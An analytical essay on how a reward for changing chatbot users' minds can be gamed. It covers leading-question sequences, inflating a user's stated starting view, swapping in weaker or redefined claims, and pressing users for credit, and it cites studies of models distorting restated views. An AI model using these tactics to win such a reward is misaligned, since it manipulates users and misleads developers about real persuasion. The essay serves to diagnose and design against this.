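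These findings are compatible with two different views of public opinion. In the first, people have stable opinions that bad questions measure inaccurately. In the second, many people have no settled opinion and form one when asked, from whatever comes to mind. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, trace the dispute to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people's answers to policy questions change so much over time that they hardly seem to be opinions at all. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later argued that people hold conflicting considerations on most issues and sample from them when they answer. Christopher Achen, defending the first view, argued that vague questions could produce the same instability. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues found that much of the instability disappears when researchers average answers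 to several questions on the same subject.

Unstable opinions are hard to tell from poor measurement, because both make people's answers vary. Freeder and colleagues reasoned that people who know where the parties or candidates stand on an issue should have steadier opinions, and tested this with surveys that had interviewed the same people twice, years apart. In an American survey from 1972 and 1976, they averaged four questions on economic policy to reduce measurement error. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.88 among people who had placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.36 among people who had placed them correctly on none. If bad questions were the main problem, both groups should have looked unstable before the averaging and fairly stable after it. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions, and that only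 about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

This is good evidence against the bent ruler as a general account, though it concerns changes over years rather than within a single questionnaire. Positions in between are also possible. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) estimated people's ideal answers separately from how much each issue mattered to them. Changing the order of two questions mainly changed how much weight people gave each issue, and had only a weak effect on their ideal answers. A person could therefore keep the same opinion on every issue and still give a different answer because a different issue seemed more pressing.

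Researchers in "quantum cognition" take the idea of unsettled opinions furthest. They borrow the mathematics of quantum physics, in which a measurement can change the thing measured, without supposing that the brain is a quantum device. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) explain in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* that standard models assume a person's attitudes are fixed at any given moment, while quantum models allow them to be undetermined until somebody asks. The Ipsos results break the laws of classical probability, as Brody argues they do, only if the final question was the same for both groups and the earlier questions revealed opinions without affecting them, and neither assumption looks safe. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also found that the simplest quantum models fail on most of the available data. Brody shows that the standard version can't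 fit the Ipsos poll, because it doesn't allow the most popular answer to gain share from one question to the next, as happened when 52% was followed by 81%.

The dispute affects what counts as a real update. If opinions are stable, a leading question leaves the user's credence alone and changes only the answer they express or the claim they have in mind. If people construct their answers, there may be no single credence of 0.80 behind them. A user who says 40% after hearing about hard cases may mean it, and may also mean it when they say 80% the next morning, no longer thinking of those cases. One answer is then weak evidence of what the user believes, and a real update would have to be a lasting change in the answers they give across a range of neutral settings. A reward based on the last message in a chat is unreliable on either view.

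### When the effects are small

Question order barely changes the answers to many questions. Rating Bush first made people gloomier about the country, but asking about the country first hardly changed Bush's ratings. In 2003, Pew found more support for legal partnerships between gay couples when the question came after one about same-sex marriage (45%, against 37%), but order did not significantly affect answers about marriage itself. In the 1979 abortion experiment, order also mainly affected one of the two questions, and support for abortion in the case of a serious birth defect was 84% in one order and 83% in the other. A natural explanation is that people had clearer views on Bush, marriage and birth defects than on the vaguer questions asked alongside them.

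Smith has some direct evidence that question order affects weak attitudes more. In the survey about confidence in companies, order made the most difference to people who had agreed with exactly three of the six gloomy statements. Of these people, 33% had a great deal of confidence in companies in one order and 10% in the other. Smith suspects that many of them had no firm view and answered more or less at random, but calls this explanation plausible and unproven. YouGov likewise expected views on Ukraine to be harder to shift than views on the human rights convention, and they were. But the Ukraine questions gave no reasons for either side, so that comparison can't show that strength of opinion made the difference.

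Strong feelings don't always protect people from these effects, and the evenhandedness effect in fact depends on them. Americans in 1948 gave such different answers about Communist reporters because most of them distrusted Communist countries but also believed in fair play, and a question can set one firm conviction against another. Education doesn't seem to help much either, since Stark and colleagues found no sign that it weakened the order effects they studied.

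A small average change can also hide larger changes in opposite directions. When Smith grouped people by their attitudes to public spending, questions about spending made most of them less likely to object to their taxes but made those keenest to cut budgets more likely to object, so the effects partly cancelled out. The 11-point difference in the Ipsos poll therefore means that at least 11% of people would have answered differently after the other series of questions, and the true share could be much higher.

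### Five questions about the under-16s ban

The user from the earlier example has a credence of 0.80 that social media should be banned for under-16s. An assistant could set up an apparent change of mind by asking a series of questions like Sir Humphrey's.

| Question | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Do you worry about teenagers who feel lonely? | Brings a consideration to mind and collects an easy yes |
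| 2. Did you know that some teenagers with rare illnesses have met others like them only online? | Supplies information that favours one side |
| 3. Should parents have a say in how their own children spend their time? | Secures a principle that the user will want to be consistent with |
| 4. How hard would it be for those teenagers to lose the only friends who understand them? | Presupposes that a ban would cut them off |
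| 5. So do you agree that the government shouldn't force a blanket ban on every under-16? | Uses loaded terms ("force", "blanket"), invites a yes and swaps the claim for a stricter one |

None of these questions is outrageous, and a thoughtful friend might ask any of the first three. The user can answer all five candidly and agree at the end, because they initially gave a ban with no exceptions a credence of only 0.50. Much of the push toward agreement comes from question 4, which presupposes that patient support groups would be lost. A law could exempt those groups, but the user may not think of that reply because the question is about how hard the loss would be, not whether it would happen.

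The design that Ipsos would have needed can separate the effect of the first four questions from the effect of the fifth question's wording. Suppose the developer randomly divides similar users into four groups. One group gets all five questions, another gets the first four followed by the plain question "Should social media be banned for under-16s?", a third gets only question 5, and the last gets only the plain question. Comparing the two groups that end with the plain question shows the effect of the lead-in, and comparing the two that had no lead-in shows the effect of the wording. If the lead-in lowers support on the plain question, some of the drop may be a real change in belief, because users who had never heard of the online groups in question 2 have learned something relevant.

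## How does misstating a person's starting view create a change?

Leading questions influence the user's final answer, but an assistant can get the same score by misstating the user's starting view instead.

Suppose the user who gives the under-16s ban a credence of 0.80 writes, "I think a ban is right," and the assistant replies, "So you're certain that a ban is the answer." In the earlier version of this conversation, the user let the word "certain" pass. This time the user objects, "Not certain. I'd say 80%." The user has corrected the assistant's mistake without changing their view. But if a judge takes the assistant's summary as the starting point, the user will seem to have softened from near certainty within two messages, which looks like success.

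| What happens | Recorded start | Recorded end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User objects, but the judge keeps the assistant's version as the baseline | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| User lets it pass and later gives a candid answer | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| User objects, and the correction replaces the baseline | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Baseline inflation means recording a person's starting view as stronger, broader or cruder than it was. It can happen without a numerical rating. If the assistant says, "So you'd keep teenagers off the internet altogether," the user has to deny something they never believed, and the denial looks like a retreat. The assistant gains whether or not the user objects, unless somebody corrects the baseline. If the reward counts movement in either direction, understating the view works just as well.

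### Why people say yes to a bad summary

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of real talk in close detail, call this kind of restatement a formulation (Heritage and Watson, 1979, *Formulations as conversational objects*). Roca-Cuberes, in *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions*, explains that a formulation preserves some of what a person said, deletes some and transforms the rest, and that it calls for the person to confirm or reject the result. It can give the gist, which is a summary, or the upshot, which is an implication the speaker hadn't spelled out. In an invented example of an upshot, one person mentions a quarrel with John and the other asks whether that means the two will be separating.

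It is easier to confirm a restatement of your view than to reject it. Heritage and Watson argued that conversation favours confirmation, because a flat "no" implies that the other person wasn't listening or didn't understand. People who reject a restatement often add some agreement to soften the rejection. A "yes" is therefore rather weak evidence that the restatement was right.

Roca-Cuberes describes a psychiatrist at a Spanish hospital in 1999 interviewing a woman who had been admitted the day before. She had been talking about "my business", a shop that sold gifts and jewellery from all over the world, and had called herself, with a smile, an artist at selling. Her husband was a jeweller. The psychiatrist interrupted with "So you worked as a shop assistant basically", and she said "Yes yes". The psychiatrist added that her husband worked as a designer. She agreed to that too, said with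 a laugh that there was more to come, and went back to her talent for selling.

The psychiatrist's restatement kept the fact that the woman worked in a shop but left out that she owned it, making her sound like an employee. It also raised her husband's status. Roca-Cuberes argues that these changes helped the psychiatrist recast her marital problems as subordination to her husband. It is less clear why she agreed. She may have served customers and thought "basically" covered the rest, or she may have just wanted to get on with her story. If a log recorded her "yes" as her starting view and she later described herself as a business owner, her opinion of herself would seem to have risen during the interview.

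In a television interview in September 2006, the journalist Iñaki Gabilondo asked Mariano Rajoy, then leader of Spain's opposition, what would be happening with the Basque armed group ETA if he were prime minister. Rajoy described a pact between the main parties that ruled out political negotiation. Gabilondo concluded that there would be no ETA truce in that case. Rajoy paused for a second and said nobody knew that. Gabilondo suggested that the truce seemed connected to the current process, and Rajoy rejected this more firmly. He agreed only when Gabilondo asked whether a truce was worth exploring. A judge that took Gabilondo's first restatement as Rajoy's starting view would conclude that Rajoy moved from a hard line to a soft one, although he had never accepted that restatement. However, Roca-Cuberes thinks both men made some concessions.

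Roca-Cuberes chose these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often people leave an inaccurate restatement uncorrected. The difference between them may come from the speakers' situations. Politicians are practised at rejecting what interviewers attribute to them, while the patient was talking to someone whose job was to decide whether she belonged in hospital. A chatbot user risks little by objecting but also has little reason to do so.

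People sometimes weaken a claim even when nobody has restated it. Schegloff (2004), in *On Dispensability*, describes a man who said that some tanks were Alex's. When his listener said "Hah?", he changed the claim to "Those're Alex's tanks, weren't they?" After a "Pardon me?", he asked whether they belonged to Alex. The listener had given no argument. Schegloff reads retreats like this as a response to disagreement that seems to be coming, though in many cases speakers respond to such prompts by repeating what they said. An assistant that asks "Sorry, what do you mean?" might get a milder version of the claim, which a judge could score as a change in belief.

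### Straw men

In argumentation theory, a straw man is a restatement of someone's view in a form that is easier to attack. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) discusses a textbook case in which a citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertisements on radio and television because they encourage teenagers to drink. An industry representative replies that people have been drinking for thousands of years and you can't get them to give it up. The citizen hadn't proposed that anyone give up drinking, and would naturally reply, "I only want the adverts banned." That reply would count as a retreat from prohibition if the representative's version were taken as the citizen's starting view.

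Distorting a view is only one way to misrepresent it. Talisse and Aikin (2006) added a second in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) describes it as choosing a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresenting the state of the whole debate. In 2011 Scott Aikin and John Casey called this the weak man, extended it to picking the weakest of one person's arguments, and added the hollow man, in which the attacker makes up the position. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) notes that hollow men often come with a vague "some say", which hides that nobody in particular holds the view.

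| Form | In a conversation about the ban | Could careless summarising cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man (distortion) | "I think a ban is right" becomes "You're certain" | Easily, by dropping "I think" |
| Weak man (selection) | The user gives four reasons and the summary keeps only the feeblest | Easily, since any short summary has to select |
| Hollow man (invention) | "Some people on your side want to confiscate every phone" | Not by omission alone, since somebody has to supply the new content |

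A hollow man affects the baseline only if the judge attributes the invented view to the user.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* argues that none of these moves is always a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point. The moves become fallacies when they shut down an argument too early or make the other person look incompetent. This rule seems sensible for judging arguers, but it doesn't help with scoring, because a friendly exaggeration puts the same wrong figure in the log as a hostile one.

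Restating a view as better than it was, which the paper calls the iron man, can make a belief appear to change too. Suppose a student complains that nobody could reason in John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. The professor credits him with a subtler objection about how social relations make us who we are. This may be good teaching, but if the student nods, a judge comparing his first words with the version he accepted will think his view became more sophisticated in a single exchange.

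Misquotation puts extra pressure on the person misquoted. Walton and Macagno (2011), in *Quotations and Presumptions*, treat a quotation as a reminder of a past commitment, so anyone who now says something different has to explain why. One example is from the 1985 trial in Toronto of the Holocaust denier Ernst Zündel. The defence lawyer told Rudolf Vrba, who had escaped from Auschwitz, that Vrba had put a bunker's height at six and a half to seven feet the day before, and asked, "Is it shrinking now?" When the lawyer pressed him on the same figure at another point, Vrba said he hadn't gone there with a tape to measure the height. The lawyer had treated a rough estimate as an exact figure, so any other estimate looked like a change of story. An assistant does much the same when it turns "pretty sure" into 95%.

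Even an exact quotation can misrepresent a person's view. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, list selective quotation and the neglect of qualifications among the ways to manipulate what someone seems committed to. In the later papers, they propose checking the attributed view against the original text and then repairing it. The check is easy in a chat, where the log contains the user's own words and a judge could see that the user wrote "think" and the assistant wrote "certain". But "I think a ban is right" fits a credence of 0.65 as well as one of 0.80, so the judge can tell that a restatement went too far without knowing what the baseline should have been.

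### How faithfully do language models restate opinions?

Language models often alter what they restate, even when they haven't been rewarded for it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that model-written summaries of product reviews changed the sentiment in 26.5% of cases. Researchers picked examples with extreme changes and showed 70 people either the summary or the original. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading summaries and 52% after reading originals.

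Most of the changes were milder than those examples. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, found that the most common shift in reviews was from positive to neutral, and complete reversals were rare. The models were mostly small or old, and another model labelled the sentiment, so some of the recorded changes may be labelling errors.

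Sentiment is also only a rough measure of someone's position on a claim. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested positions directly, using 112 debate propositions and nine models. They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked it to write an argument. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. Random guessing would recover the original stance 20% of the time. The best model recovered it 69% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 59% of the time.

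The errors mostly made stances more extreme. For seven of the nine models, the most common mistake was to turn a moderate stance into the strong version on the same side. GPT-5.4 correctly identified "agree strongly" almost every time but plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time. Its overall figures imply that it turned about 82% of moderate stances into extreme ones, but fewer than 1% of extreme stances into moderate ones. Liu and colleagues point out that if the models only had trouble judging intensity, they would make errors in both directions.

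Some of this exaggeration happened when the model wrote the arguments, which matters less here because real users write their own messages. To separate exaggeration in writing from exaggeration in reading, Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether the use of AI should be abandoned. In arguments the model had written to express ordinary disagreement, the majority of readers never saw strong disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently did. The test covered only one proposition, but it suggests that a model can read a view as stronger than it is.

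If a model misread real users at that 82% rate, and recorded 0.95 each time for a true 0.80, the average apparent drop would be about 0.12 even if nobody changed their mind. The best remedy Liu and colleagues tried was to have GPT-5.4 check its work as an impartial reviewer and reason for longer. That raised the overall rate to 77.5%, but by the same arithmetic, the model still misread about 30% of moderate stances as extreme.

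Models may restate a claim less faithfully when they disagree with it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim matched what models believe, and asked 22 versions of various models to summarise them. Every aligned model was less faithful to the claims it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some models weakened "confirmed" to "claims", while others reported the opposite of the source without warning. In one large model, training on preferred and rejected answers raised the share of these silent reversals on safety-related topics from 6.2% to 46.9%. Asking models to reason first made several of the larger ones less faithful, perhaps because it gave them more room to evaluate a claim they only had to report.

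The same study found much less of a problem with matters of opinion. When asked directly for a summary, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time on subjective topics, such as politics and morality. The risk is therefore greater for users who hold false factual beliefs, the users whose minds developers might most want an assistant to change. However, the study's documents read like reports from large institutions, and models may treat a user's own words differently.

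Models can also pull views towards the middle. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that extensive use of AI in writing essays produced a 70% change in the essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. Models also seem to misrepresent unusual views more than common ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether most Americans would disagree with them, and found that every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than the rest. The direction of the error thus varies with the task, and training on a belief-revision reward would presumably favour whichever direction scored best.

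*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that models playing citizens often changed position even when they couldn't see what the others had said, and that reminding them of their starting positions sharply reduced these changes. An incorrect reminder would probably move a simulated user towards a position it never held, though the study didn't test this.

### Restating as good listening

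Restating a person's view is still useful because it lets a careful listener check whether they have understood it, and Roca-Cuberes observes that formulations seem to serve this purpose in ordinary conversation. An assistant that silently took "I think" to mean "I am certain" would have the same wrong baseline, and the user would have no chance to correct it. Restating can also be a form of flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts summaries that signal understanding among six kinds of sycophantic behaviour in chatbots. But a flattering summary doesn't change the baseline if it is accurate.

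Checking differs from baseline inflation because the user has a real chance to reject the restatement, and the corrected version becomes the baseline. "So you're certain, but what about teenagers with rare illnesses?" gives the user two things to answer, and most people will answer the second. It is better to ask "How sure are you?" and wait than to restate the view and pause, because the user then supplies the figure and doesn't have to contradict anyone. Even a considered "yes" isn't conclusive, since people sometimes fail to notice that a view attributed to them isn't theirs, an effect called choice blindness. The same worry applies to a well-known study of conspiracy beliefs, in which participants rated a model's summary of what they believed.

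Replacing the baseline can erase a real update. Some people believe they are certain until they hear somebody describe them that way. If the user began at 0.95, heard the word "certain", thought about it and settled on 0.80, the restatement caused a real change in belief. The log looks the same when the assistant has simply misstated the user's starting view, and a reader could tell the two cases apart only with a figure that the user gave before the assistant's first message.

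## When is agreement with a weaker claim mistaken for a change of mind?

An assistant can record a user's starting view correctly and still make it appear to change by asking about a weaker claim. Suppose a user thinks that all the big social media apps harm children, and then agrees that some of them do. A careless judge may conclude that the user has softened their view, although anyone who believes the first claim already believes the second.

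There are several ways to swap a claim like this. The examples below come from an invented conversation about keeping under-16s off social media.

| Change | What the user says first | What the user agrees to later | Can a consistent person hold both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All" to "some" | All the big apps harm children | Some of the big apps harm children | Yes, the first entails the second |
| "Is" to "might be" | Social media is making teenagers anxious | Social media might be making teenagers anxious | Yes, the first entails the second |
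| Narrower scope | The law should keep under-16s off all social media | The law should keep under-16s off TikTok | Yes, the first entails the second |
| Added exception | No under-16 should have an account | A fifteen-year-old with a rare illness should be able to join a patient group | Only if "no under-16" was loose talk |
| Redefined term | I'm for a ban (companies must close children's accounts) | I'm against a ban (families must pay fines) | Yes, "ban" has changed its meaning |
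| Policy to motive | The government should ban under-16s | Some politicians back a ban to win votes | Yes, a good policy can have cynical supporters |
| Conclusion to premise | The government should ban under-16s | Many children would get round a ban | Yes, the user may have other reasons |

### The arithmetic of a weaker claim

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Write p for the user's opening claim and w for a weaker claim that it entails. Since w is true in every case where p is true, and perhaps in some others,

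P(w) = P(p) + P(w and not p)

and so P(w) ≥ P(p). Suppose a user gives a credence of 0.60 to "all the big apps harm children" and 0.35 to "some do, but not all". Their credence in "some do" is then 0.95, before and after the conversation, and agreeing to it takes nothing away from the 0.60.

A judge that compares the two numbers can mistake this agreement for a 0.35 increase in the user's confidence, while one that compares the wording can mistake it for backing down from "all" to "some".

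In polls, more people accept the weaker claim. In Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), a survey of 4,005 Canadians, 75% supported keeping under-16s off all social media and 87% supported keeping them off certain apps. A milder policy can attract more support even when the stricter one doesn't entail it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 56% of Americans supported a ban for under-16s, while 85% supported making companies get parental consent before a minor opens an account. An assistant that moves the conversation from a ban to parental consent will therefore get agreement from a large majority, including people who still want the ban.

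### Why "some" sounds like "not all"

The judge's mistake rests on a reasonable inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains that people who say "Some athletes smoke" usually imply that not all of them do, although the sentence doesn't mean that. The speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. But if somebody asks whether all athletes smoke and you reply that some do, you're probably implying that you don't know about the rest.

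According to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), listeners infer "not all" from "some" because the speaker chose the weaker word when a stronger one was available. But when an assistant asks, "Would you agree that some apps harm children?" and the user says yes, the assistant chose the word. The user could have added "all of them", so not doing so may be slight evidence that they doubt the stronger claim, but it is much weaker evidence than if they had chosen "some" themselves.

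Whether a model acting as judge takes "some" to mean "not all" may depend on how long it thinks. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. Thinking for longer made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. GPT-5 gave the "not all" reading 20.6 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 8.9 points more often with more effort.

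Short and long thinking can also have opposite effects. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37.2 points more often with 128 tokens of thinking, but 21.8 points less often with 1,024. A developer who shortened the judge's thinking to save money could therefore change the number of "revisions" it found in the same conversations. However, Kou and colleagues tested isolated sentences, and a judge given the whole conversation might do better.

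A judge may also attribute "not all" to the user because it is plausible. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that two large models accepted every "not all" statement in the test even without seeing the sentence meant to imply it. More context doesn't always help. In excerpts from real conversations, the models had to recognise an implied belief and then lower its probability when a later remark undercut it. The best model did both in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people.

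### Doubting a stricter claim

An assistant can also substitute a stricter claim, as it did with the user who gave 0.80 to a ban on social media for under-16s (p) and 0.50 to a ban with no exceptions (q). Because q entails p, a person can doubt q and still be confident in p. This user gave the remaining 0.50 to two other possibilities, with 0.30 for a ban with exceptions and 0.20 for no ban.

Now suppose some hard cases convince this user that a ban without exceptions would be wrong. Their credence in q falls to zero, and their new credence in p depends on how they redistribute the 0.50 they had assigned to q.

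| What the law should be | Before | After, if the rest grows in proportion | After, if all of it goes to a ban with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without exceptions (q) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban with exceptions | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| No ban | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A ban of either sort (p) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The middle column applies the standard rule for someone who learns only that q is false. Under that rule, giving up q can be a reason to lose some confidence in p. The last column seems more natural if the hard cases are ones that a sensible law could exempt. In both columns, the user would answer "no" to a ban without exceptions, so we can't tell from that answer whether their view of a ban in general has changed.

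Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s* (2026) reports that 69% of British adults supported a law requiring social media companies to use age checks to keep out under-16s. Support fell to 50% if everyone in the country had to upload an ID or credit card, and to 48% if the law also banned virtual private networks, which people can use to get round the checks. An assistant that asked first about the plain law and then about compulsory ID could see about one adult in five withdraw support, even though nobody had changed their mind.

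Sometimes, however, the added condition is a consequence of the original proposal. If no ban could work without checking every adult's ID, a user who hadn't realised this and now opposes the ban has changed their mind about p for a good reason.

### Would the user have agreed at the start?

A useful test is whether the user would have accepted the later claim at the start of the conversation. If so, they didn't change their mind by agreeing to it, though the conversation may have changed something else.

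Many supporters of a social media ban would agree to statements that sound like concessions without anyone arguing with them first. The Angus Reid Institute found that 70% of Canadians who supported a full ban also agreed that parents, not governments, should be mainly responsible for regulating teenagers' use of social media. In Britain, YouGov found that 46% of people who supported a ban expected it to be not very effective or not at all effective.

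Agreement this common is weak evidence of persuasion. Suppose a conversation lowers support for the ban in 20% of its supporters. If 90% of those people then agree that parents should be in charge, and so do 70% of the supporters whose minds haven't changed, only 24% of the people who agree have changed their minds about the ban. That is barely more than the 20% among all supporters, so the judge learns almost nothing from a "yes".

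The test is hard to apply because the user never said whether they agreed with the weaker claim before the conversation. Asking them afterwards relies on their memory of what they used to think, which the conversation may have influenced. A developer could instead put the claim to similar people who haven't had the conversation. That would show how many would have agreed anyway, but not whether this user was one of them.

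The test must also be limited to what the user would have accepted if asked plainly, without argument. If it included anything the user might have accepted after an hour's thought, most good teaching would not count as changing someone's mind.

Exceptions are the hardest case because accepting one does contradict an unqualified claim. Suppose a different user gives 0.80 to "no under-16 should have an account" and means it literally. After hearing about the teenager with a rare illness, they give 0.90 to letting that teenager have one. The two claims can't both be true, so a consistent person's credences in them can't add up to more than 1. This user's credence in the original claim must have fallen from 0.80 to 0.10 or less, which is a large and real update.

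It is often unclear whether people mean "all" literally. In Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary*, 25% of adults said abortion should be legal in all cases. When the survey then asked whether there should be any exceptions, about a quarter of this group said yes. So did about one in five of the 10% who had said abortion should be illegal in all cases. These people may have been speaking loosely, or the follow-up question may have made them think of a case they had overlooked. Either way, an assistant that got the same answer from them should not attribute it to an argument. But most people in both groups stood by "all cases". If an argument later led one of them to accept an exception, it would be wrong to dismiss that as a change of wording.

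Narrowing a view can also be real progress. Someone who goes from wanting to ban every app to wanting to ban only a few, with an exemption for patient groups, may have a more workable policy and a better idea of why they support it. The forum r/ChangeMyView lets people award a delta for a partial change. A reward could also credit partial changes, as long as the record includes which claim the user gave up and which they kept. In this example, it would be accurate to record that the person no longer wants to ban every app, but not that they now oppose a ban.

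### Motte and bailey

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) compared a related habit, moving between a strong claim and a weak one, to a medieval castle with a stone tower on a mound (the motte) surrounded by pleasant but poorly defended land (the bailey). The bailey stands for a bold claim that a speaker would like to hold but can't easily defend. When critics attack it, the speaker retreats to the motte, a modest claim that is easy to defend, and returns to the bold claim once they have gone.

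A standard example is the claim that reality is socially constructed. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a blog post that helped to popularise the motte-and-bailey idea, gives the uncontroversial reading, that people experience the world through their society's categories. For example, one culture may call a bluish-green shade blue and another may call it green. The bold reading is that no world exists independently of human beings. A speaker can assert the bold reading and, when somebody objects, say they only meant the uncontroversial one.

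In a motte-and-bailey, the speaker weakens their own claim to keep the strong one, which can hide that they lost the argument. In the examples above, the assistant weakens the user's claim, and the user still believes the original. The weaker restatement can make it look as if the user lost the argument when they didn't.

A user might defend a total ban, fall back on "children need some protection" when the assistant presses them, and call for a total ban again the next morning. A judge that sees only the first conversation will probably mistake the retreat for a change of mind. The assistant can also misrepresent the user's view by getting them to agree that a ban has drawbacks and then announcing that they no longer want one. In a 2014 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel described a similar fallacy, in which someone presents arguments for a modest claim (the motte) as if they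 supported a bold one (the bailey).

Shackel added in the same post that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims, so different people can defend different parts of it. That makes it risky to accuse an individual of retreating to a weaker claim. A user who has only ever wanted some protection for children isn't retreating when they say so, even if other supporters of a ban want much more. Treating this as a retreat would misstate the user's starting view.

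### When a word changes its meaning

The entailment argument doesn't help when a term is redefined, because the sentence stays the same. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a better tool in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), where he calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His opening example is William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the far side. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

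Chalmers proposes a method for checking whether a dispute is about more than a word. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute has some substance, and if they can't, it was probably only verbal. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything else to do with Pluto.

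He also describes a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. When two people define a word differently, they replace it with two new words, such as "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", and check whether they disagree about either.

The same method works on one person at two times, treating the user before and after the conversation as the two parties. Suppose our user supports a ban at 0.80, and by "ban" means a rule requiring companies to close children's accounts. The assistant says that a ban means fining families whose children log on, and the user replies, "Then I'm against it. Maybe 10%." We can call the two policies ban₁ and ban₂, and then describe each without the word "ban".

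| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should have to close under-16s' accounts (ban₁) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Families should pay a fine if a child under 16 uses an account (ban₂) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The logged credence in "a ban" fell from 0.80 to 0.10, but the user hasn't changed their mind about either policy. If their credence in ban₁ had fallen to 0.60, part of the change would have been real, much as Chalmers allows that a dispute can be only partly verbal. The assistant's definition is also odd, because Australia's law makes the companies responsible for enforcement and doesn't fine parents.

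Redefining a word can also produce false agreement. Chalmers notes that people sometimes accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. For example, an assistant that opposes a ban could use "ban" to mean parental controls. The assistant and the user would then both be "for a ban" while disagreeing about the law as much as before.

The replacement wording may be ambiguous too. "Social media" might or might not include YouTube, and among Canadians who would ban only certain apps, 88% would ban TikTok but only 48% would ban YouTube. Chalmers advises repeating the method on the new word. This can't go on forever, because some words may express ideas too basic to put in other terms. He gives "good" as a possible example, and "should" in a policy claim may be another.

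The choice of words also matters when it has practical consequences, as in laws and contracts. If a parliament were voting on a bill that fined families and called this a ban, the user's representative would know from the user's opposition to "the ban" how the user wanted the vote to go, even though the user's views on both policies had not changed.

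## What does a forum that rewards admitted changes of view show?

The closest thing to a belief-revision reward outside artificial intelligence is probably r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum running since 2013. People post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and the commenter gains a point. Commenters are therefore in much the same position as the assistant, because both are rewarded when someone else admits to a change of mind.

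### How the delta system works

Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) quote the forum's rules in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*. Posters must hold the view themselves, be open to changing it, explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters and be ready to reply within three hours. Direct replies must challenge some aspect of the view, "however minor", or ask a clarifying question. Anyone who has acknowledged or even hinted that their view has changed "in some way" should award a delta. Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) report in *What Gets Echoed?* that the forum also asks for an explanation of the change. According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), whose collection of threads many later studies use, a program called DeltaBot then confirms the award and keeps a public leaderboard.

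These rules encourage people to award deltas. The version that Musi and colleagues quote has no instruction to withhold a delta you don't mean, and it forbids accusing anyone of being unwilling to change their view. The automatic checks are also minimal. Dayter and Messerli, in *Persuasive language and features of formality on the R/CHANGEMYVIEW subreddit*, explain that DeltaBot checks for at least 50 characters of text alongside the delta. In a comment on Econlib's *change my view* (2015), a forum moderator recalled the minimum as about 200 and added that nobody can award a delta to the original poster. A polite but insincere delta of two sentences would pass these checks, though the forum's moderators may catch some obvious cases.

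Dayter and Messerli summarise interviews from 2017 in which users named earning deltas, the forum's points, as one of their main reasons for taking part, and said that many posters have no real interest in changing their views. In their own sample of delta-winning comments, they found commenters asking for a delta or asking posters whether their view had changed. One commenter told a poster that a view can change more than once, and that the numbers had disproved the poster's claim about which kind of Buddhism is most common. An assistant trained on a belief-revision reward might learn to press for credit in the same way.

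Still, the forum avoids some of the problems of scoring a chat. Posters write down their opening view in their own words, so a commenter can't easily exaggerate it. They also decide whether their view has changed and explain why in public. The main remaining risks are that a poster awards a delta out of courtesy or for agreeing to a different claim.

### What a delta covers

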